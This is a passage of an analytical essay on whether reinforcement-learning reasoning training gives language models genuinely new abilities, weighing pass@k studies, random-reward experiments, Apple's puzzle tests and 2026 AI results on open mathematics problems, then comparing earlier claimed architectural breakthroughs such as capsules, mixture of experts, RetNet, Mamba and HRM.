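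The best-known evidence that reasoning training adds no new abilities comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly using GRPO. It tests them on six sets of maths problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. It also makes similar comparisons on coding and on maths problems with images, starting from models that already had some further training.

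The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, had reported a similar pattern in a single model.

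Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found them about as likely as the answers it tended to write itself. They conclude that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, but this check covered only two AIME problems, which is very little support for a claim about all reasoning.

Their own training runs also show a smaller loss than the headline result suggests. These are the scores of a 7-billion-weight model on competition problems that were not in its training data:

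| Training steps | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by about five points. In a comparison of six training algorithms, the trained models mostly scored within two points of the base model when given 256 attempts per problem, and one algorithm scored slightly higher than the base model on all three sets of problems. These runs are good evidence that training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, but weaker evidence that training normally narrows it.

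Part of the loss comes from reduced variety. Training makes successful approaches more likely, so the model tries fewer unusual ones. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random until its output was as varied as the base model's, which recovered some, but not all, of the lost problems. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped a little.

By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1 by training on its written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns, while reinforcement learning only selects among those it already has. But R1 got its own reasoning largely from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V3-Base. Either that larger base model already contained the patterns or reinforcement learning produced them, and an experiment on small Qwen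 models can't determine which.

### Large gains from very little information

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model can already do, it shouldn't need much information. In April 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion weights on a single algebra problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. One problem can't teach a model all the mathematics in that test. However, most of the gain came from learning to present answers in the expected format, and the team estimated that other improvements added 8.6 points.

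Two months later, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a larger Qwen maths model with rewards unrelated to correctness. Correct rewards raised its MATH500 score by 29.1 points, but random rewards, which should cancel out on average, raised it by 21.4, and rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Shao's team traced the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which limits increases in the probability of rare tokens more than increases for tokens that are already likely. Training therefore strengthened the model's existing habits. One of them was to write Python code while solving a problem, and this model happened to be right more often when it did so.

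Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from the same random rewards, so the result depends on what was in the base model. Leaked test questions may be part of the explanation. Another group gave the Qwen maths model the first 60% of each MATH500 question, and the model completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. These experiments show that scores can rise a lot with almost no learning, but many of them use one family of models and one benchmark, so they are a poor basis for generalizing about reasoning training.

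In 2025, Aayush Karan and Yilun Du introduced a way to sample better answers from a base model without further training. Their method favours complete answers that the model considers probable, by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft and usually keeping the more probable version. On MATH500, it raised a Qwen maths model's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. On a coding benchmark, the base model scored 57.3% with this method, compared with 53.7% for the trained model.

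The sampling method uses no correct answers or rewards, so its results are better evidence that the base model already had the ability than the random-reward results are. But it generates several times as many tokens for each answer, so reasoning training still saves a lot of computation when people use the model repeatedly. The method was also compared with a short training run on a small model, and a sampling method that matches such a run might still perform much worse than R1.

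### Longer training on harder tasks

This leaves open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually add new abilities. The longest run in the table above had 450 steps, while R1-Zero had 10,400. *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning), published by a team at Nvidia in May 2025, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the model from settling too early on a few approaches, the team penalized drift from a regularly updated reference model, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero.

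Accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from about 4% to 59%. On some tasks, including a kind of planning puzzle that was not in the training data, the starting model failed in all 256 attempts and the trained model often succeeded. But on several maths benchmarks, when both models were given many attempts, the trained model did no better than the starting model or did worse, as Yue and colleagues had found. The team noticed that gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. This would reconcile much of the evidence, since Yue and colleagues mainly tested mathematics, which Qwen's pre-training had covered heavily.

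ProRL also has weaknesses. Some of the improvement on logic puzzles came from learning the required answer format. The starting model was a distilled version of R1, so it had already learned long reasoning from a much stronger model.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inventing a skill that could not have been in any base model's training data. Lifan Yuan and colleagues did this in 2025 using made-up functions that rearrange strings of letters. They first taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying two in a row. The model learned to apply longer sequences than it had been trained on, while fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not teach this. In that experiment, reinforcement learning produced a general ability to combine skills, although the individual skills came from earlier training.

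*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues in its title, which goes on to specify capacity "beyond the base model". A curriculum is a planned order of practice, usually from easy to hard. To see why the order could matter, suppose a problem requires 50 correct decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem is

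$$0.5^{50}\approx 10^{-15}$$

Reinforcement learning on this problem would achieve nothing, because every attempt would fail. A similar problem with 5 decisions is solvable 1 time in 32, so a group of 16 attempts has about a 40% chance of containing a success. If practice on short problems raises the model's accuracy to 95% per decision, and this carries over to long ones, the chance of solving the original problem becomes

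$$0.95^{50}\approx 7.7\%$$

The model would then solve about 1 long problem in 13, where before it would have needed around a quadrillion attempts to solve one. The base model could already make every decision this example requires, so whether the training created an ability or brought one out is partly a question of wording. But a model that succeeds once in a quadrillion attempts can't solve the problem in practice.

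### Lucky guesses and realistic numbers of attempts

Pass@k has a particular problem on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who picked numbers at random 1,024 times would hit the right one

$$1-0.999^{1024}\approx 64\%$$

of the time. At that number of attempts, the score says little about mathematics unless someone also reads the reasoning. Yue and colleagues knew this and checked by hand. On the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved, they found at least one valid chain of thought for 5 of 6 problems from the base model and 4 of 6 from the trained one. They also got similar results in coding, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore can't explain all of their findings, although six problems are not many.

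In June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. They used an 8-billion-weight model to judge the reasoning in attempts at the 2024 and 2025 AIME. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with reasoning training stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. When only the answer counted, the base model caught up after many attempts, but seemed to do so largely by reaching right answers through wrong reasoning.

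That result depends on the judge, which can miss errors and might rate a trained model's tidier writing too highly. It also shows that training makes correct reasoning more common, though the base model could already produce it occasionally. Wen's team argues that training should have this effect even when the reward depends only on the answer, because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

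Claims that a base model can't do something have a similar weakness. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model's zero scores in ProRL could reflect small but nonzero success rates. Yue and colleagues also acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. The measure is therefore informative only for numbers of attempts that someone might make in practice.

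A high pass@k is also useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A program's tests can do this, but a person who can't check proofs gains little from having 256 different ones. Picking the right attempt is also an ability, and training improves it. When Zhang and colleagues trained ByteDance's model to judge solutions to programming problems, the share of its "correct" verdicts that were right rose from about 78% to 89%. Much of their system's improvement over a single attempt came from choosing among several.

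### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, while researchers were arguing about pass@k, Apple published a more general criticism of reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. The paper used four puzzles because their difficulty can be adjusted without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

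"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles where every move could be checked. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and used fewer tokens, while the reasoning models did better at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As reasoning models approached that point, they began to write less, even though they were well below their token limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

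Critics soon attacked the design. In one puzzle, a boat that holds three has to carry pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left together. Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author, pointed out that this is impossible with six or more pairs, yet the models scored zero for failing to do it. Lawsen also argued that long solutions to the Tower of Hanoi ran into output limits, and found that models did well with 15 disks when he asked for a program that prints the moves.

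The point about the river puzzle was correct, but output limits explain only part of the failure. If a move takes about 10 tokens to write, a 10-disk puzzle requires roughly 10,000 tokens, well below the 64,000 that Apple allowed. A Spanish team that repeated the tests in July 2025 still saw models fail at around eight disks. On solvable river puzzles, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs, though a large enough boat makes that puzzle repetitive.

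The remaining weakness seems to be reliability over many steps. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, with software that asked for one move at a time and took votes among repeated answers. The result is little evidence about reasoning training, because the software did the planning. But it does show that failing at a long puzzle is weak evidence about whether a model can handle the individual steps.

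Later results in mathematics made Apple's wider conclusion hard to defend. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how jarring it was to read about a "complete accuracy collapse" and then see reasoning models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open research problem in one attempt. But Apple's experiments are still a fair record of how models from early 2025 handled long, mechanical tasks without tools.

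### Open problems in 2026

The results that followed are harder to explain as better recall of known solutions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that an internal version of Astra found with about $2,000 worth of tokens. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for about 90 years. The proof comes with a computer-checked version in the language Lean. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

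To see how unusual this was, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the preceding six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. These figures don't support the sceptical explanation that AI systems mainly find counterexamples. A counterexample refutes a general statement with a single case, and a program can look for one by generating and checking enormous numbers of candidates, so success at this might reflect many attempts instead of better reasoning.

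The results were similar in OpenAI's 6 October release, which covered 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. OpenAI fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a result.

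The amount of computation also limits how much repeated guessing could have contributed. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this is 1 million to 20 million tokens. If an attempt takes 50,000 tokens, that allows 20 to 400 attempts, about the range in which researchers compare base and trained models. The most prominent result in the release, which restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, came from a different procedure and probably took far more computation.

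The model's training text did not contain these solutions, but it may have contained many of their parts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and called those solutions "deeply creative". Leech and colleagues note that the stated contribution of the paper on the zeta function is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. This resembles the experiment with made-up functions, where the model gained the ability to combine existing parts. Mathematicians often work this way too, so calling it "bringing out existing abilities" would set a standard for novelty that few human discoveries meet.

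Even so, the results don't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. The base models behind them are probably much stronger than the ones Yue and colleagues tested, and better pre-training could have supplied many of the ideas. To separate the effects of pre-training and reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the base models a few hundred attempts at the same problems and check the proofs with Lean.

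### A forecast made in early 2025

In its essay arguing that reasoning models continued earlier trends, Epoch AI also estimated a chance of about 3 in 5 that by the end of 2027 an AI would be better than top human mathematicians at proving theorems. The AI would have 30 days to find a correct proof or disproof of any given mathematical statement, and would have to succeed more often than any individual mathematician could in the same time.

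Nobody has run that contest with a fair sample of statements, but the outcome on open problems is clear. A mathematician who solved even one of the 4,000 problems in a month would have done very well, and OpenAI's model fully solved more than 200. The forecast seems to have come true more than a year early, and odds of 3 in 5 look low in hindsight.

Epoch AI expected rapid progress in mathematics because proofs are easy to check, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of feedback without human examples. The essay compared the situation with the years before AlphaGo, when DeepMind's Go programs improved rapidly with more computation. Results beyond the best mathematicians would be more surprising if reinforcement learning could only make a base model more consistent, so they are some evidence for Epoch AI's account. That evidence is limited because a base model trained on the whole mathematical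 literature may already contain combinations of ideas that no individual would think of.

### What companies have disclosed about training

The companies have published little that would help answer this question. In October, OpenAI disclosed the average computation per result, the number of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues add that the prompts are available for only those ten results. The announcement doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the model, how large the model is or how much of its training was reinforcement learning.

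In an interview with Scientific American, OpenAI researchers discussed the model that won Olympiad gold in 2025. They described reinforcement learning in general terms and said that near the end they had let the model think for hours instead of minutes, which brought surprisingly large gains. This suggests that both reasoning training and test-time compute were important, but it does not show how much each contributed.

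The source of the training data is also uncertain. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on related problems with Alpöge. They had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training. If the drafts were in the training data, the Navier–Stokes proof would be weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can produce without human help. That would not affect the proof's correctness or the hundreds of results in other fields.

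## Earlier claims of an architectural breakthrough and what became of them

It can take years to tell whether a field has abandoned an older method, so the sixth test is easier to apply to earlier breakthroughs than to reasoning models. Since 2017, researchers have presented many new designs as improvements on standard networks or replacements for them. Some are now widely used, but none has replaced the Transformer the way the Transformer replaced recurrent networks.

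### The Transformer as the standard of comparison

"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) made fairly narrow claims. It reported record scores on two translation tests, at "a small fraction of the training costs" of the best earlier models, and showed that the Transformer also worked for parsing English sentences. The larger model scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system. On English-to-French it led by only half a point, 41.8 to 41.3, and the smaller model scored below several earlier systems. The more consistent advantage was that the models needed less computation to train. On eight GPUs, the smaller model trained in 12 hours and the larger one in three and a half days.

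In 2018, OpenAI used the Transformer for its first GPT, and Google used it for BERT, a model for analysing text. Recurrent networks were still common a year later. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes a set of tests for comparing AI hardware, which included a Transformer and Google's older translation system, built from recurrent networks called LSTMs. The organizers chose the older system to represent the many applications of recurrent networks, although it was less accurate. In 2020, Google Translate still used a recurrent network to write its translations, with a Transformer to read the source text. By then, about three years after the Transformer paper came out, developers of large language models had settled on the design.

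In image recognition, the change was slower and less complete. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) compares leading results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A Transformer-based system reached 90.9% accuracy, and a convolutional network, the older design that scans an image for local patterns, reached 90.0%.

### The quadratic cost of attention

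Several later designs set out to remove the quadratic cost of attention, which means that doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. For *n* tokens and vectors of length *d*, Vaswani's team put the work per layer at about *n*²*d* for attention and *nd*² for recurrence. The ratio is

$$\frac{n^2 d}{n d^2}=\frac{n}{d}$$

Attention takes about a tenth as much computation as recurrence for a 50-token sentence with vectors of 512 numbers, the size used in the original Transformer. For 100,000 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers, attention takes about 12 times as much computation as recurrence.

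The cache of keys and values also grows with the text. In a model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and two bytes per number, each token adds one key and one value in every layer:

$$32\times 2\times 4{,}096\times 2\approx 0.5\text{ million bytes}$$

A text of 100,000 tokens then takes up about 52 gigabytes of memory, nearly four times as much as the weights of a typical model of this shape. A recurrent network's state stays the same size, so the hundred-thousandth token needs no more memory than the tenth.

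Developers have also reduced the computing resources that attention needs. DeepSeek's models, for example, store a compressed version of the keys and values. A new design has to compete with these improved Transformers, not just the 2017 version.

### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted to replace the convolutional networks that had made his reputation in image recognition. "I think the way we're doing computer vision is just wrong," he told *Wired* in 2017, as quoted in Futurism's *We’ve Finally Created an AI Network That’s Been Decades in the Making*. He told a conference that his alternative was "a much more robust way to detect objects", according to the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI*.

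A convolutional network typically keeps the strongest signal in each small area of an image and discards its exact position. Hinton's alternative uses capsules, which are small groups of artificial neurons. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and whose direction represents properties such as position, size and tilt. Capsules that detect a nose and a mouth each predict where the whole face should be, and if their predictions agree, the face capsule becomes active.

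Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, implemented this with a procedure called routing by agreement. At first, each lower capsule *i* sends its output equally to all the capsules above it. The network then adjusts the connection to each higher capsule *j*:

$$b_{ij}\leftarrow b_{ij}+\hat{u}_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

Here *û* is the lower capsule's prediction and *v* is the higher capsule's current output. If they point the same way, the product is positive and the connection gets stronger. The network repeats this about three times for every image.

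The capsule network misread 0.25% of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many weights. On pairs of overlapping digits, the error rates were 5.2% and 8.1%. On small colour photographs, however, a combination of seven capsule networks had an error rate of 10.6%, about what convolutional networks had achieved when first tried on the same test. Sabour and colleagues were more cautious than Hinton was in interviews, writing that capsules would probably need "a lot more small insights" before they could beat a highly developed technology.

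Those insights did not arrive. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) reports that routing was too slow for large tasks such as ImageNet. Five years later, the best capsule variant reached only 60% accuracy there. Mitterreiter and colleagues tested 121 versions of the architecture to find out why. In one network with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training, because the error signal faded as it passed back through the layers. The routes also hardly varied between images, so the network was not assembling parts into wholes as Hinton had intended. Research continues on a small scale, including a proof in *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) that the routing procedure converges.

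### Mixture of experts

The mixture of experts is older than it looks. The bibliography of *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to a 1991 paper, which Hinton also co-wrote. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) turned the idea into a layer that developers could insert into a larger network. The layer contains many small networks *E*, the experts, and a gating network *G* that decides how much each should contribute:

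$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

The gate sets nearly all the experts' contributions to zero, and the program skips those experts. The paper describes networks with up to thousands of experts that run only "a handful of them for every example". A network can therefore have far more weights without needing much more computation per token.

The first evidence came from translation, where this system was the best single model on both tests used in "Attention Is All You Need". It held the lead for about five months, until the smaller Transformer beat its English-to-German score with a sixth of the training compute.

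The original system placed its experts between LSTM layers, but the idea worked just as well in a Transformer, where the experts replace a layer's feed-forward network. Developers had to keep the gate from sending every token to the same few experts, and to move tokens efficiently between the chips that hold the experts. By 2025, the method was common in the largest open models, including DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. R1, one of the best-known reasoning models, is built on V3 and so relies on an architectural change from 2017.

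Hinton also co-wrote the 2017 paper, so his name was on both a lasting success and a failure that year. This suggests that a researcher's reputation is a poor guide to which designs will last.

### RetNet

*Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023) called its design, RetNet, "a strong successor to Transformer for large language models". The paper said that earlier rivals had faced an "impossible triangle" because none combined fast parallel training, efficient text generation and good performance. It claimed that RetNet offered all three.

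It keeps attention's queries, keys and values but drops the softmax. In its place, a token's influence shrinks by a fixed factor γ with each step of distance. The network maintains a state *S* of fixed size, updates it at every token, and reads from it with the query:

$$S_n=\gamma S_{n-1}+K_n^{T}V_n,\qquad \mathrm{output}_n=Q_nS_n$$

Without the softmax, one large matrix calculation over the whole text can produce the same output. Developers can therefore train the network in parallel, like a Transformer, and run it one step at a time, like a recurrent network.

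The fixed decay has a cost. In the slowest-fading part of the models that Sun's team tested, γ was 1 − 1/512. A token 1,000 positions back keeps

$$(1-1/512)^{1000}\approx 14\%$$

of its weight, and a token 10,000 positions back keeps practically none, however important it was. Some of the information may survive if later tokens pass it on.

Sun and colleagues trained models of three sizes, up to 6.7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. RetNet predicted text better than a Transformer above about 2 billion weights, and averaged 69.5% on seven language tasks, compared with the Transformer's 66.1%. With a text of about 8,000 tokens, a 7-billion-weight RetNet generated tokens 8.4 times as fast and used 70% less memory.

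These were respectable experiments, but DeepSeek later trained V3 on almost 150 times as much text. *A Survey of Retentive Network* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes considerable academic interest, with uses in speech recognition and time series as well as language. No leading developer is known to have built its main language model on RetNet. The Chinese company MiniMax came close in January 2025 with a 456-billion-weight model that used a similar attention without softmax in seven of every eight layers. Its reasoning model M1 kept that design in June, but M2 returned to full attention in October, after the company found that the kind that needed less computation did worse on complex multi-step reasoning.

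### Mamba and hybrids

Mamba belongs to a family called state-space models, which also carry a fixed-size state from token to token. Its creators, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, let the network choose what to remember. In the later version, Mamba-2, which *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) explains, the state changes roughly as follows:

$$H_t=a_tH_{t-1}+\tilde{x}_t\,b_t^{T}$$

The last term adds information about the current token and its neighbours to the state. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1, like RetNet's γ, but the network calculates it from each input. It can stay close to 1 to keep a name in the state and drop towards 0 when the subject changes.

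*Mamba* (2023) aims for "the modeling power of Transformers while scaling linearly in sequence length". It reports gains on real data with sequences of up to a million items, though its largest language model had only about 3 billion weights.

A group at Nvidia tested the claim at a larger scale in 2024, training models of 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models did well on many tasks but fell behind Transformers when they had to copy from the text or look something up in it. This is a natural weakness of a fixed-size state. If a telephone number appears early in a long document, a Transformer can go back to it when asked, but Mamba must have stored it before the question came. The team then built a hybrid with a few attention layers, which beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks they used, by an average of 2.65 percentage points.

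Most of Mamba's later success has come in hybrids. AI21's Jamba uses one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, so it stores about an eighth as many keys and values as a Transformer of the same depth. IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 also combine Mamba with attention, and Alibaba and Moonshot have built hybrids with other kinds of fixed-size memory. These hybrids need less computation for attention, but the amount still grows quadratically with the length of the text, because the remaining attention layers compare every token with every other. Mamba has replaced some attention layers in some models, which is less than the Mamba paper proposed but much more than capsules or RetNet achieved.

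### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights and solves puzzles without writing out steps. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) tests it on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule connecting them and applies it to a new grid. Wang's team reported that HRM scored 41% on the first version of ARC-AGI. DeepSeek-R1, with about 25,000 times as many weights, scored 15.8%, according to *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. Posts about HRM drew more than 4 million views.

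Wang's team credited a structure inspired by the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that both modules are Transformers. After they exchange information for a few rounds, the model produces a draft answer and determines whether to stop or repeat the process from its current state (the outer loop).

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize checked the result and then changed one part of the system at a time. HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of puzzles, impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. But when the researchers replaced its two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's without any tuning. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

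The outer loop made a much larger difference. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. When a model was trained with up to 16 passes, its first draft scored more than 15 points higher than that of a model trained without refinement.

HRM's score is also hard to compare with R1's. According to ARC Prize, HRM trains on the example grids from the puzzles it will be tested on, but not on their answers, and recognizes each puzzle by an identification number. It can't attempt a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data. R1 gets the examples in its prompt and has to work out the rule without any change to its weights. HRM still scored 31% when it was trained only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles.

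Simpler networks soon matched HRM. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the hierarchy with a single two-layer network with 7 million weights, which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. The paper won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that a substantial part of this score came from trying many transformed versions of each puzzle and taking a vote among the answers. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) reported about the same result from a small ordinary Transformer trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card.

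HRM's results were therefore real, but its hierarchy was not the main reason for them. The idea of repeated refinement has held up better, and ARC Prize saw early promise in very small networks trained this way. ARC Prize also points out that HRM's outer refinement loop resembles the Universal Transformer of 2018, so the loop was not new.

### Pathway's reasoning without written steps

Zuzanna Stamirowska's company, Pathway, describes its design as "post-Transformer". In the interview with Lorica, Stamirowska said of written chains of thought, "We're essentially gluing it on top of a transformer".

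Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, present a 150-million-weight version that solves ARC-AGI puzzles. It has a memory *S*, which changes as the model reads each example *D*, and a workspace *H*, which the model refines repeatedly once it has read all *K* examples:

$$S_t=U(S_{t-1},D_t),\qquad H_{r+1}=F(H_r,S_K)$$

The model writes out only its final answer, and its weights stay fixed throughout. Unlike HRM, it can therefore attempt a puzzle it was not trained on.

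BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with two attempts at each, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low reasoning setting, scored 34.2% and cost about 11 times as much after a price cut in July. In a press release (Pathway, 2026), Stamirowska concluded that "the bottleneck was never intelligence" but design.

The comparison favours Pathway in two ways. Its figure covers only hardware rental, while OpenAI's is a retail price. Luna is also a general-purpose model, whereas BDH-CQ is "specialized for this kind of visual reasoning", as Pathway acknowledges in *Introducing BDH-CQ* (2026). Elsewhere, the technical paper gives a cost of $0.00265 for a setting with the same score, perhaps because it was measured differently. At that cost, Luna would be about three times as expensive as BDH-CQ.

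Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes the results as independently verified, but the people who checked them have ties to the work. Two outside researchers, from Bielik AI and New York University, tested the system without access to its weights, and both are co-authors of the paper. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the Transformer, said he had replicated the results, but the press release that quotes him lists him among Pathway's investors and advisers.

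These checks are still good evidence that the system achieves its score, but weak evidence that the architecture is responsible, since Pathway has kept the exact update rules and training recipe secret. The main results also don't include an ordinary Transformer trained on the same puzzles, the comparison that changed the interpretation of HRM. A score on hidden puzzles would also help. ARC Prize runs those tests itself, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and HRM's score fell by nine points on them.

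In Pathway's own experiments, the model extended lines and copied patterns correctly every time on puzzles generated after training had ended. It sorted up to five bars by height almost perfectly but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight. Pathway had earlier reported a score of 97.4% on very hard Sudoku puzzles, where leading language models scored close to zero. But a tiny looped network has since done slightly better on puzzles of this kind, so a high score on them doesn't require a successor to the Transformer.

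Engdahl and colleagues say that early experiments with up to 600 billion weights followed scaling laws like the Transformer's. Of their claims, this one would matter most for large language models, but they have not published the data.

### How reasoning training compares

| Claim | Was the network changed? | Did the gain hold at large scale? | Did others reproduce it? | Did the field adopt it? | What did it replace? |
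|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in about three years for language | Recurrent networks |
| Capsule networks, 2017 | Yes | No | Only on small images | No | Nothing |
| Mixture of experts, 2017 | Yes, in part of a layer | Yes | Yes | Yes, in many of the largest models | One large feed-forward network per layer |
| RetNet, 2023 | Yes | Not shown | Partly, through related designs | Very little | Nothing |
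| Mamba, 2023 | Yes | Mainly in hybrids | Yes | Partly | Some attention layers |
| HRM, 2025 | Yes, but with Transformer parts | Not shown | The score, but not the explanation | Only the refinement loop | Nothing |
| Pathway's BDH-CQ, 2026 | Yes | No published data | The score, by people with ties to the work | Too early to tell | Nothing yet |
| Reasoning training, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes, in about four months | Yes, in about five months | Some prompting and search methods |

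Reasoning training is the only entry in the table that left the network alone. R1's results show that it works at large scale.

Other laboratories reproduced OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, with little help from the company. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview, and Alibaba followed a week later. Google released an experimental version of Gemini that showed its reasoning in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and method, and Moonshot announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day. Within days, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the main effect in a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game, for about $30. xAI and Anthropic released reasoning models in February, so most of the leading developers had one within about five months of o1-preview.

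Reasoning training spread far faster than the Transformer, but it was also easier to adopt. A laboratory can apply it to a base model it already has, using the same chips and much of the same software. R1-Zero's training run took just over eight days. Adopting a new architecture means pre-training a model from scratch, rewriting the software and accepting the risk that the design will fail at full size. AI companies also had far more money, chips and staff in 2024 than in 2017. Rapid adoption is strong evidence that a method is useful and easy to try, but weaker evidence that it is a large advance.

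The last entry gives the weakest support for calling reasoning models a revolution. Developers no longer need to prompt a model to think step by step, and R1 showed that they don't need tree search either. But they still pre-train Transformers to predict text and then add reasoning training. That training made good base models more valuable instead of replacing them the way the Transformer replaced LSTMs in large language models.

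### What separated the claims that lasted

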